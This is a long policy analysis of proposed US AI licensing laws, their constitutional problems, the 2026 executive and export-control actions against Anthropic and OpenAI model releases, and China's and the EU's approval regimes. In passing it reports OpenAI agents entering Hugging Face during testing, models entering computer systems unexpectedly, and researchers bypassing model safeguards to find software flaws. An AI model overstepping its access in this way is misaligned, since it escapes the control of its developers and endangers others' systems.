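Developers challenging a licence requirement would begin with *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*. Export rules required a mathematician to obtain a licence before publishing the source code of an encryption program. In 1999, an appeals court panel held that the code was expression and that the licence requirement was an unconstitutional restraint. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so the decision is not binding. But another appeals court also held, in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), that the First Amendment protects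 source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

Developers would need a further argument that training is protected as speech, because it happens before anything is published. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court wrote that both creating and spreading information count as speech. In 1983, the Court had struck down a Minnesota tax on newspapers' paper and ink, although paper and ink express nothing by themselves. A developer could argue that computation is to AI what paper and ink are to newspapers, and that requiring a licence to use it restricts everything a model might later help people say.

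The government would answer that it is regulating what a model does. People learn from reading source code, but not much from reading billions of weights. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that software can be speech but upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order was aimed at the program's function. Courts usually ask whether a rule of this kind serves an important government purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas, and whether it restricts much more speech than it needs to. Preventing a cyberattack on a hospital would easily meet the first requirement. The Minnesota tax also singled out the press, whereas an AI licence would apply equally to a model that designs chemicals and one that writes essays.

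The government probably has the better argument on training. A rule about isolation, theft and dangerous abilities has little to do with any message, and starting up 100,000 chips looks more like an industrial process than publishing. Publishing weights is harder to call, because researchers share them to communicate their results. Either kind of licence would face a serious legal challenge if officials could refuse it because they disliked the political content of a model's output. The 2024 bill's short list of physical and cyber risks would have protected it from that challenge, though the list left out loss of control.

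### Permission as a prior restraint

A prior restraint is an order or rule that forbids speech before it occurs, and courts treat it with more suspicion than punishment afterwards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film licensing censors to decide quickly and, if they wanted to block a film, to start the court case themselves and prove they were entitled to block it. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that these procedures were unnecessary for park permits that did not depend on what people planned to say. Such permits still need clear standards and a way to challenge a refusal in court.

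Much therefore depends on which comparison a judge accepts. If publishing weights is like showing a film, the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill is very vulnerable to legal challenge, because it forbids new releases indefinitely without any decision about the particular model. The 2024 bill would also have had trouble, because developers would have had to appeal a refusal to the department that issued it. If a model is more like a drug or an aircraft, an agency may keep it off the market until the applicant has shown that it is safe, which is not considered censorship.

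Careful drafting can reduce the risk under either view. Anthropic's draft bill comes closest to the *Freedman* procedure because officials would have to persuade a judge before blocking a model. It would also return the burden of proof to the government, removing one of the main purposes of a licence. A compromise would let the agency deny training permits on its own authority, but require it to go to court within a fixed number of days to stop a developer from publishing finished weights.

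### How precisely Congress must write the law

Congress may let an agency fill in the details of a law if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has applied this test leniently and has not struck down a statute under it since 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it voted six to three to uphold a law that lets an agency set compulsory contributions from telephone companies. But several justices favour a stricter test, so a careful drafter would not rely on the current one alone.

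The bills differ in who could change the threshold. Under the 2024 bill, only Congress could. Under S. 2938, according to CongressDocket, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it. The Sanders–Casar bill would let the secretary adjust the threshold every year, and according to Wilkins, the secretary would have total authority to define "advanced" AI. Annual changes would keep the threshold up to date, but they would also affect who could go to prison. The Supreme Court upheld a similar power in *Touby v. United States* (1991), which concerned the attorney general's authority to temporarily add drugs to the list of banned substances. The court found that Congress had placed enough limits on that authority. An AI law could likewise limit the secretary's power by requiring the secretary to set the threshold where models begin to pose a stated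 kind of danger, and to publish the evidence.

The Court also expects Congress to speak clearly when it gives an agency power over a question of great economic and political importance. A statute with the words "no person may train a covered model without a licence" would meet this requirement. The requirement is a greater obstacle to officials who try to base a licensing system on older laws.

Criminal laws must also give people fair notice of what is illegal. Suppose officials test a model on 40 kinds of mental work, and it outperforms the average adult on 30 of them and the best specialists on 10. The model would be illegal superintelligence if the law compares models with average adults, because it exceeds human performance across most domains, but it would be legal if the law compares them with the best specialists. A researcher facing 20 years in prison is entitled to know which comparison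 applies. The recklessness requirement helps, because prosecutors would have to show that the researcher knew of the risk, but the department should still publish its tests before anyone can be charged under them.

### Prospects in the Congress of 2027

The Sanders–Casar bill and S. 2938 will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses and choose the committee chairs, so a licensing bill could get the hearings and vote it had little chance of under the Republicans, but passing it into law will be much harder.

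President Trump, whose term runs until January 2029, can veto any of these bills. If every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. The Standard reports that his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released. In September 2026, he told the United Nations that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme to control AI", according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. But his administration has intervened in individual releases without a statute, so he may object less to government control than to a law that limits his own discretion.

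To reach the president, most bills must first overcome the filibuster, a Senate practice that lets a minority block a bill unless 60 senators vote to end debate. Democrats would need Republican votes or a change in the rules. Taxes and spending can avoid the filibuster through the budget process, but Senate rules exclude measures whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. A training licence would probably fail that test. A levy on developers or public money for safety research would have a better chance, so the funding share may be easier to get through the Senate than the licence, although Trump could veto that too.

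Some Republicans want legislation. In September, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Hawley has worked with Blumenthal on AI since 2023. But his proposals have moved from a licence towards compulsory testing, and the Obernolte–Trahan draft offers Republicans a temporary block on state laws, which they value, in return for new federal duties.

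Democrats also disagree among themselves. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona representative who helped introduce the House bill, wants a pause and a ban to be the party's priority from the first day. Jayapal would break up companies as well as license them, and would let states adopt stricter rules, which the Obernolte–Trahan draft would prevent. Trahan has backed audits without a licence. Wilkins says it is not yet clear whether more moderate Democrats will support the Sanders–Casar bill. Its sponsors could probably win some of them over by raising the threshold to 10^26 and giving the pause an end date, but they would then have to persuade supporters who endorsed the bill because it was strict to accept the changes.

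## Government approval in practice: the United States and China

While the licensing bills were in committee, the US executive branch began to decide which frontier models companies could release, and to whom. It used an executive order, private letters and informal requests. China has required approval for public AI services since 2023, while the European Union has opted for notification instead of approval.

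### An order that disclaims licensing

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Two months earlier, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*). The order directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are "covered frontier models".

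The order also called for a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. A draft that Trump declined to sign in May had set the period at 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. The order does not limit how long officials may ask the developer to keep the model from everyone else after the first partners receive it.

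Section 3(c) provides that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as their authority for a licence, but this does not rule out a licence requirement under other laws, because section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under those laws.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary system leaves gaps if a major developer declines to take part, or if 30 days is too short to find the dangers. It adds that storing sensitive details of many models in federal systems would create a target for attackers.

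### Export controls on two models

On 12 June, shortly after Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is-informed" letter, a notice that certain exports need a licence. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

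An American company had warned senior officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards and use the models to find and exploit software flaws, according to press reports that Mayer Brown cites. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports that Anthropic regarded the weaknesses as minor and common to other models. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which relies on a copy seen by Bloomberg.

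Commerce has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but it had never used one to bar every foreign national from a product. Its legal argument was also new. The department cited a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. To apply either to Anthropic's customers, it had to treat using a model over the internet as an export, although the user never receives the weights. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that remote access to software was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power now.

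If the new reading is correct, an American company could need a licence whenever an employee in Toronto typed a question into a controlled model. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to cancel the order, arguing partly that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

Lutnick relaxed the controls in two steps. A letter of 26 June allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex and to its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also committed to work with the government on protocols and standards for releases. A third letter, of 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

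A product that earned $10 billion a year would lose about $493 million of sales in 18 days, minus whatever customers spent on the company's older models. That is over three times the estimated cost of a 30-day wait before training on 100,000 rented chips. Delay can therefore cost a developer far more once customers depend on a model than before training starts.

### GPT-5.6 and the August framework

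OpenAI planned to make its GPT-5.6 models widely available on 26 June. At the government's request, it gave them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The National's *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (2026) quotes the company as calling this a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the models broadly.

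The discussions lasted longer than the 12-day public delay. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic switched off its models on 12 June (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). Officials therefore had at least 26 days to raise concerns before the reported clearance.

In July, CNBC reported that the government would also have to approve the lists of partners that receive the two companies' cybersecurity models early. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* describes this as moving the choice of partners from the companies to the government. A White House official replied that the government does not approve releases and that companies take part voluntarily.

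Agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, and the White House invited industry partners to discuss it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House refused to disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework. In September a coalition from the left and right asked for the framework to be published. By 13 October the text was still secret, and Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

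### The accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as a promise by the companies to police themselves, with internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. In early October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to lead the government's work on AI.

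The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with officials on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they are to hire an outside auditor and set up an internal monitoring team by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, which should ensure that models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways. They will also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

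The accord therefore addresses the kind of failure behind the 2026 incidents, and its controls can apply before a model is released. But a company that misses a deadline does not break the law. The export controls were legally binding, but they governed who could use a finished model.

The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a body that will coordinate investigations and prosecutions and have no role in approving models. A bill introduced on 10 November would make National Security Agency reviews compulsory before a model's release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

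### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the government now effectively controls model releases. He accepts that no single step created a licensing system. But when officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, the company had already seen what happened to Anthropic, and he thinks any developer would understand the threat.

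Others had used similar language earlier. On 18 June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described the controls on Anthropic as "effectively creating a licensing regime". On the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the arrangement a de facto preapproval system. The foundation generally favours less regulation than Conner does, so the description isn't simply a Democratic attack on Trump.

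The administration rejects it. Quartz (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". But Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Commerce Department's export controls, told a House committee in July that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of a model if they don't follow the route in the executive order. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also attributed the action against Anthropic to the government's own assessment of the risks and denied that a phone call had prompted it.

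The label also faces a legal objection. A Just Security article on the executive order argued that officials could not lawfully create a compulsory permit without a statute, and that courts would quickly stop them if they tried. On this view, a developer that received only a request could refuse it and launch. The objection is correct about the order, but it offers developers less protection in practice because Commerce did cite a statute when it restricted Anthropic. It is uncertain whether that statute covers AI models, and 18 days is very little time to get a court ruling.

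A developer might give in to the threat even without believing it is legal. Suppose OpenAI had thought that refusing the government's request might lead to a 60-day shutdown, and that each lost day would do equal harm. If OpenAI had put the chance of a shutdown above one in five, it would have expected less harm from accepting a 12-day delay than from refusing.

| Feature of a licence | Anthropic, 12–30 June | GPT-5.6 | August framework |
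|---|---|---|---|
| Going ahead without permission is illegal | Yes, for access by foreigners | No | No |
| Public criteria | None | None | None; the benchmark is classified |
| Deadline for a decision | None | None | None published; early access lasts up to 30 days |
| Written reasons | None in the first letter | None published | Unknown |
| Appeal | A lawsuit | No formal decision to appeal | The order creates no enforceable rights |
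| Permission needed to train | No | No | No |

Anthropic was subject to a real licence requirement for 18 days, which Conner's phrase "de facto" somewhat understates. OpenAI could lawfully have launched without approval, so in its case the phrase overstates the law. The arrangement since August is closest to an informal blocking power, backed by the threat of export controls. Conner's phrase would become more accurate if a developer declined to take part and Commerce responded with another letter. No such case has become public.

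None of these approvals applied to a training run. However, until 26 June export rules barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using Mythos 5 without a licence, which would have hindered any who were testing or improving the model. An ordinary rule about release would not have affected them.

### Powers that already exist

The June letters were less surprising to lawyers who had read LawAI's 2024 study of existing government powers, which rated export rules as already in use and likely to be used further. The study covered laws that would let the government track and license the hardware for frontier AI and the creation and spread of models. It included even implausible candidates and did not estimate how likely any of them were to survive a legal challenge.

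The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that Congress must renew periodically, came first on the list. One part lets the president demand information from companies, and the revoked 2023 order probably relied on it to require reports on training runs. Another part lets the president prioritise certain contracts and allocate resources for national defence. In principle, officials could use this to direct chips towards some projects and away from others. Critics say that a law about production cannot justify restrictions. LawAI doubted that argument, but no court had ruled on it.

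The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president impose broad economic sanctions after declaring an emergency that originates largely abroad. The government can also attach conditions to its contracts, but these would bind only companies that want federal business. A section of the Communications Act of 1934 allows the government to seize or shut down electronic devices, possibly including servers, in a national emergency, though LawAI thought the section was unlikely to be used.

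These powers are better suited to slowing a model's spread than to licensing its training. Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer from earlier, trains a model in Texas with American staff and American chips. It exports nothing while training, so an export rule gives officials little to control. They could demand reports under the Defense Production Act, and perhaps interfere with Larkfield's supply of chips. But those steps would fall well short of a full licensing system, which LawAI thinks would almost certainly need a new law.

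### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Providers must complete a security assessment and a filing if their service is open to the public in mainland China and could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, the requirement covers nearly every general-purpose chatbot. A company or university that develops a model without offering it to the public is exempt, so China does not license training under these rules either.

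The provider tests its own service or hires someone to test it. It then sends the results, with information about the model and its training data, to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. Provincial officials examine the application and may test the service themselves before passing the application to the national office. The regulator publishes a list of the services that have completed the process. An app that uses another company's approved model usually needs only a simpler local registration.

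A technical document of February 2024, known as TC260-003, sets out what the provider should test. It lists 31 risks in five groups, which include violating "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct and infringing people's rights. For the training data, staff have to inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items and find at least 96% acceptable. The tests of the finished service also have numerical pass marks:

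| Test | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The third test penalises a provider that passes the second by refusing everything. But a service could still pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000. These pass marks suit ordinary content moderation much better than catastrophic risks, where a single answer that helped someone build a weapon could matter more than hundreds of rude ones. The tests also measure the content of answers, not how well a model can break into computers, which is the ability that alarmed American officials.

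According to the Cyberspace Administration, 302 services had completed the filing by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. The total reached 346 by the end of March 2025. The regulator therefore accepted about 20 services a month in 2024, as many as the hypothetical American agency described earlier would handle in a year. Standard tests and provincial offices make this possible. The regulator does not publish how many applicants fail or give up, so the totals do not measure how strict officials are.

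In China, a service offered to the public and covered by the rules cannot lawfully launch until it completes the procedure. The authorities call this a filing, which normally means giving information to the government. As in the United States, the official name understates the government's control, though a Chinese developer can at least look up most of the tests it has to pass.

### Notification in the European Union

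The EU's AI Act gives officials no power to approve a general-purpose model before its release. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model has reached or will reach 10^25 FLOP of training compute, but does not have to wait for an answer. The Commission's guidelines expect developers to estimate the total before starting a large run, so officials can hear about a model months before its training is finished.

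Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties that apply above the threshold, including the duty to protect the weights. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand information, examine a model, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. The developer can challenge a decision in the EU's courts.

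Larkfield's planned run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would be 30 times the EU threshold. If Larkfield intended to sell the model in Europe, it would notify the Commission and could begin training the same day. In China it would have to file only before offering the model to the public. In the United States it could train the model first, and officials might then ask for a limited release. None of the three governments would delay the run, so none has tested how well officials can judge a training plan.

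### Speed, secrecy and discretion

The American government can act very quickly. Kessler testified that an is-informed letter can skip the review by several departments that an ordinary export licence receives, and the one to Anthropic did. If a model were about to help a foreign army attack a power grid, a review lasting months would come too late. But because the government acted quickly without preparing, its order was crude and cut off American hospitals and banks as well as foreign spies. Saif Khan, a former adviser to President Biden, complained that officials had not hired the necessary experts beforehand and had created an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS.

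A prepared agency could act just as fast and do less damage. It could, for example, keep a list of organisations that defend critical infrastructure and exempt them on the first day, which took Commerce two weeks for Mythos 5. It could also make emergency orders expire after 14 days unless officials gave their reasons to a judge, so that urgent decisions did not become permanent by default.

Some secrecy is reasonable. If officials published the exact hacking exercises in the benchmark, developers could train their models to do badly on them, and criminals might learn which attacks worry the government most. These risks don't justify hiding who has to take part. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the dangerous test material classified but publishing a threshold based on computing power or abilities, so developers know whether they face a review.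 The EU already publishes such a threshold, and China publishes its pass marks but not every question officials may ask.

Secret rules also favour companies that have seen them. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large developers previewed the American framework while open-source developers were largely left out. A small company that has not seen the rules might redesign a model unnecessarily or discover too late that officials object to it.

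Discretion is harder to judge because some of it is unavoidable. Officials had to decide which organisations most needed Mythos 5, and no rule written a year earlier could have named them. But officials might also use discretion to reward friends and punish critics. Conner imagines an administration that gives its own party early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the other party. The worry is more than theoretical because Anthropic was already fighting the Defense Department in court over its designation as a supply chain risk when Commerce restricted its models. That timing does not prove retaliation, since the reported security concern was plausible and Conner himself accepts that another administration might have done the same.

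Without published reasons, however, outsiders cannot tell a justified restriction from a vindictive one, and neither can a court that has to decide quickly. The export control law makes this worse by exempting most decisions from the usual judicial review of agencies, so a challenger generally has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute sets a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. Conner would add mandatory disclosure and a possible override by Congress. A licensing law could include all of these, but Congress would also have to restrict the use of export controls against models that have passed review. Otherwise officials could approve a model under the new law and then force its withdrawal with a private letter.

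## Effects on competition, open models and countries without licences

A licensing law with published criteria, deadlines and appeals would avoid many of the faults of the American arrangement. It could still do harm by protecting the companies that already lead, by keeping developers from publishing powerful models, or by shifting frontier work to countries that require no licence.

### The cost of applying

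Some costs of an application are about the same for every developer. Suppose the lawyers, security inspections and tests cost $20 million. Larkfield, the imaginary developer, would spend about $432 million renting 100,000 chips for three months, so the application would add less than 5% to that cost. A rival renting 20,000 chips for the same period would spend $86 million, so the application would add 23%.

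Waiting burdens the smaller company more, relative to its budget, because the cost depends on the number of idle chips and a large company can usually put waiting chips to other work, such as serving its existing customers. If Larkfield found work for four fifths of its chips during a 30-day review, it would lose $29 million instead of $144 million. The smaller company, with nothing else to run, would also lose $29 million, a third of its planned spending on chips for the whole run.

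In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) predict that licensing would leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models. They warn that many organisations could then make the same mistake. Suppose five employers screen job applications with separate tools, each with a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a particular applicant. All five would reject her about once in 3,100 cases if their errors were unrelated, but once in five if they all used the same model. A security flaw in a widely used model would likewise expose every application built on it.

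Howard argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that, under the kind of licence Anderljung and colleagues discussed, a newcomer would have to ask permission just as it was about to match the leaders. The leaders could meanwhile use the unrestricted versions of their own models to build better ones. Newcomers sometimes transform the industry. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues note in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024) that OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT. Smith thinks licensing could work but warns that overbroad rules could lock in the dominance of a few powerful companies.

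### Evidence from other licensed industries

Critics of licensing often point to the drug industry. Guha and colleagues cite a study of 63 drugs and biological medicines that the FDA approved between 2009 and 2018, which put the median cost of bringing one to market at $1.141 billion. The industry is expensive to enter, but this figure covers all research and development, including tests on people that a responsible company would run even if the law did not require them, so it doesn't measure how much of the expense comes from the FDA.

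The FDA also approves medical devices that contain AI. It approved 64 in 2018 and 221 in 2023, and the total had reached 950 by August 2024. Requiring approval didn't stop this industry from growing, though these figures don't count the small companies that gave up or never tried. Another study that Guha and colleagues cite found that new therapeutic devices faced meaningful competition only from established manufacturers.

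The evidence on occupational licensing is mixed. A 2015 White House report found that licensing reduced employment in the licensed occupations. Studies of previously unregulated healthcare occupations found that the quality of service improved after licensing began, but other research suggests that each further tightening of the requirements brings a smaller improvement. The employment findings have little relevance to AI, because they concern large numbers of individual workers rather than ten companies. The findings on quality are more relevant to AI, where a first set of safety requirements for developers would probably achieve more than later additions.

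Aviation resembles frontier AI more closely, because a few large manufacturers submit a small number of very expensive products for certification. When *Certified Safe* appeared in 2024, American commercial aviation had had only two deaths since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. A collision over Washington then killed 67 people in January 2025. Certification was not the only reason for the good years, since pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also prevent accidents. The industry has not remained very competitive either, as Boeing and Airbus build most of the world's large airliners. But the cost of designing an airliner would probably keep the number of manufacturers low even without certification, and the cost of developing frontier models would probably have the same effect without licences.

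None of these comparisons is exact. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) lists several ways in which drug-style approval suits frontier AI badly, including that the product is hard to define and the harms are deeply uncertain. Guha and colleagues also report that the FDA may have shortened its drug reviews partly by relying on less evidence. An AI agency that shortened its reviews to help start-ups might do the same.

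### Capture and the case of Sam Altman

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. An AI agency with ten licensees would depend on them for test results, technical advice and experienced staff, and its officials might hope to work for them later. Such closeness can lead to decisions like the FAA's exemption for the Boeing 737 MAX.

Companies can also influence a licensing law before it passes. Guha and colleagues cite research linking lobbying by physicians' groups to a higher chance that a state licenses healthcare occupations. Kapoor and Narayanan saw the 2023 lobbying for AI licences the same way, and expected licensed companies to dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders.

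Critics often cite Sam Altman's changing statements as evidence for this suspicion. In May 2023, he asked Congress for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", as quoted by Brookings. Microsoft also called that year for licences for large models and the data centres that host them.

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 and said that requiring developers to vet their systems before releasing them would be "disastrous" for the industry (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025). Asked whether the government's standards institute needed to set standards for AI, he answered, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." The other three witnesses, including Microsoft president Brad Smith, said yes. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) notes that a different party had come to power since his first appearance.

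The two statements concern slightly different rules, since Altman's 2025 statement was about approval before release. But a company that considers release approval disastrous would be unlikely to welcome a training licence, which can stop a project earlier. In June 2026, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. This was an informal version of the approval Altman had condemned, and OpenAI did not accept it as a permanent rule.

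Altman's opposition to prior approval in 2025 suggests that licences don't simply enrich the leading companies. A company probably favours a licence when it can easily meet the terms and its rivals cannot, and changes its mind when the terms or the politics change. Congress should therefore give little weight to either his endorsement or his opposition, and concentrate on who would write the tests and who would pay the agency.

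Some protections against regulatory capture are fairly simple. Congress could charge fees that rise with the size of the training run, make officials wait two years before joining a licensee, and require the agency to publish its reasons for each decision. Guha and colleagues suggest trying regulatory sandboxes before a licensing system begins. In a sandbox, companies test new products under official supervision, so a start-up could learn what evidence a licence would require before it had to apply for one.

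### How far a high threshold helps

Supporters of licensing answer the competition objection mainly by proposing a high threshold. Larkfield's smaller rival would use about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, so it would need a licence under a threshold of 10^25 but not under one of 10^26. Belfield expects the frontier to move far beyond most companies' means. He writes that by 2030 the largest run could use 2 × 10^29 FLOP in a 5-gigawatt data centre, after investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. No start-up or university could raise that much, and he expects compliance to be a small fraction of the cost for developers that could.

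A discount for small applicants is a good answer to the complaint about fixed costs, but it does less for competition at the frontier. If only five companies can afford the chips and the agency wrongly refuses one of them a licence, the frontier loses a fifth of its competitors. A quick and independent appeal would protect competition there better than the discount would.

Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that a threshold could keep working for long. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to train an image-recognition model to the same standard fell by a factor of 44, or about 1.7 a year. If costs fell at that rate, training an ability that costs $70 million today would cost $1 million in about eight years. At the faster rates used earlier for language models, it would take about three years. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that once many people can afford the training, no government could police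 them all, so a licence would delay the spread of an ability by a few years at most.

They also mention Falcon, one of the best open models of 2023, which they estimate cost less than $1 million to train on 384 chips over 60 days. Falcon is a weaker example than it seems because, even at full speed, those chips could have performed only about 6 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of 10^26.

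Howard suggests that volunteers could evade a threshold by linking their gaming computers over the internet. If a million computers each contributed 10^13 useful operations per second around the clock, they would reach 10^26 operations in 116 days. Slow home connections would make this take much longer, and nobody could recruit a million people in secret. But officials who noticed the project would have to stop private citizens from using their own computers, which few democracies would accept.

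The complaints that a licence is unenforceable and that it crushes competition can both be true if honest start-ups obey the law and criminals ignore it. For now, criminals could hardly train a frontier model without anyone noticing, so evasion will become a serious problem only as training costs fall. The few years gained by a licence could also be valuable, because software companies could repair a great many flaws in three to eight years if they used the time for that.

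### Open-weight models

A training licence requirement could end open-weight models at the frontier even if it doesn't mention them. If the agency asks for evidence that a model will remain safe in use, a company that offers it as a service can point to its filters, monitoring and power to cut off a customer. A developer that publishes the weights has none of these controls over downloaded copies. Howard points out that a developer could train an open model in exactly the same way as an approved closed one and still be unable to give the same guarantees, because anyone could retrain it for another purpose.

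Developers could still publish open models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and better methods would keep improving these models. But open models would fall further and further behind, because they would stay under the threshold while the largest training runs kept growing.

Open models have usually been somewhat behind closed ones. In July 2023, by Howard's account, the best open models were about as good as the cheaper commercial ones, but not as good as GPT-4. In 2026, the models at the centre of the security incidents and the government's controls were still closed. The size of the gap affects how much danger publication adds. When an open model can do only what closed services already do, publishing it mainly frees attackers from those services' safeguards. An open model ahead of the closed ones would give attackers an ability that nobody had yet prepared for.

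If licensing rules kept developers from releasing model weights, outside researchers would lose the ability to study a model's internal workings, retrain it and repeat one another's experiments. A chat service shows them only its answers. Howard notes that most websites run on open-source software such as Linux and Apache, which anyone can examine for flaws. Guha and colleagues agree that openness has helped people find and fix security problems. Customers such as hospitals can also run an open model on their own computers, keep patient records there, and continue using it if a supplier has to switch off its models, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

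Open models are only partly comparable to ordinary software. When a volunteer fixes a flaw in Linux, users can protect themselves by installing the corrected version. But if a published model can help someone attack a water system, an attacker who has downloaded it can keep using it after a safer version is released.

Guha and colleagues want regulators to compare the help a model gives with what people could already find without it. In a 2023 experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chatbots gave students information about how someone might cause a pandemic. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia, and they suggest that governments might do better to control laboratories and dangerous materials. Their criticism of the 2023 evidence is reasonable, but models have since become much more capable. In 2026, a preview of Mythos found thousands of unknown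 software flaws, which no encyclopedia could have done. Cyberattacks also require no laboratory or rare material that officials could control instead.

Howard is most concerned that licensing would concentrate power. A few companies would have full use of the strongest models, and everyone else would have a restricted service. People who wanted full access would steal the weights, bribe employees or seek jobs at the companies, and the companies might eventually become more powerful than governments. Publishing the weights would reduce this inequality but not remove it, because a company with 100,000 chips can run far more copies of a model than a university with 100. Howard is right, though, that safeguards on a public service do not restrain the company behind it. Rules on internal use would restrain the company more directly than publishing the weights, and the law could also give independent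 researchers access to the full model.

He is less convincing when he argues that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. OpenAI was still testing its agents when they entered Hugging Face, so development already involved dangerous use.

A regulator could approve the training of a model and the publication of its weights separately. Testers would receive the weights and a budget, perhaps $1 million, and try to remove the safeguards and retrain the model to do harm. If the modified model gave attackers little beyond what existing tools offer, the developer could publish the weights. Otherwise, it could sell access to the model and apply again when defenders were better prepared. The testers would need to leave a wide margin for error, because people will find better ways to retrain the model after its release.

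### Whether rivals would overtake

When Sanders and Casar announced their bill, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, responded that banning advances in AI would be a serious mistake. Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that the benefits of AI are already tangible while many of the gravest risks remain speculative. He wants safety research and testing to continue alongside development. He added that China would not stop just because the United States did, so the bill would give China a strategic advantage and do nothing to eliminate the underlying risks.

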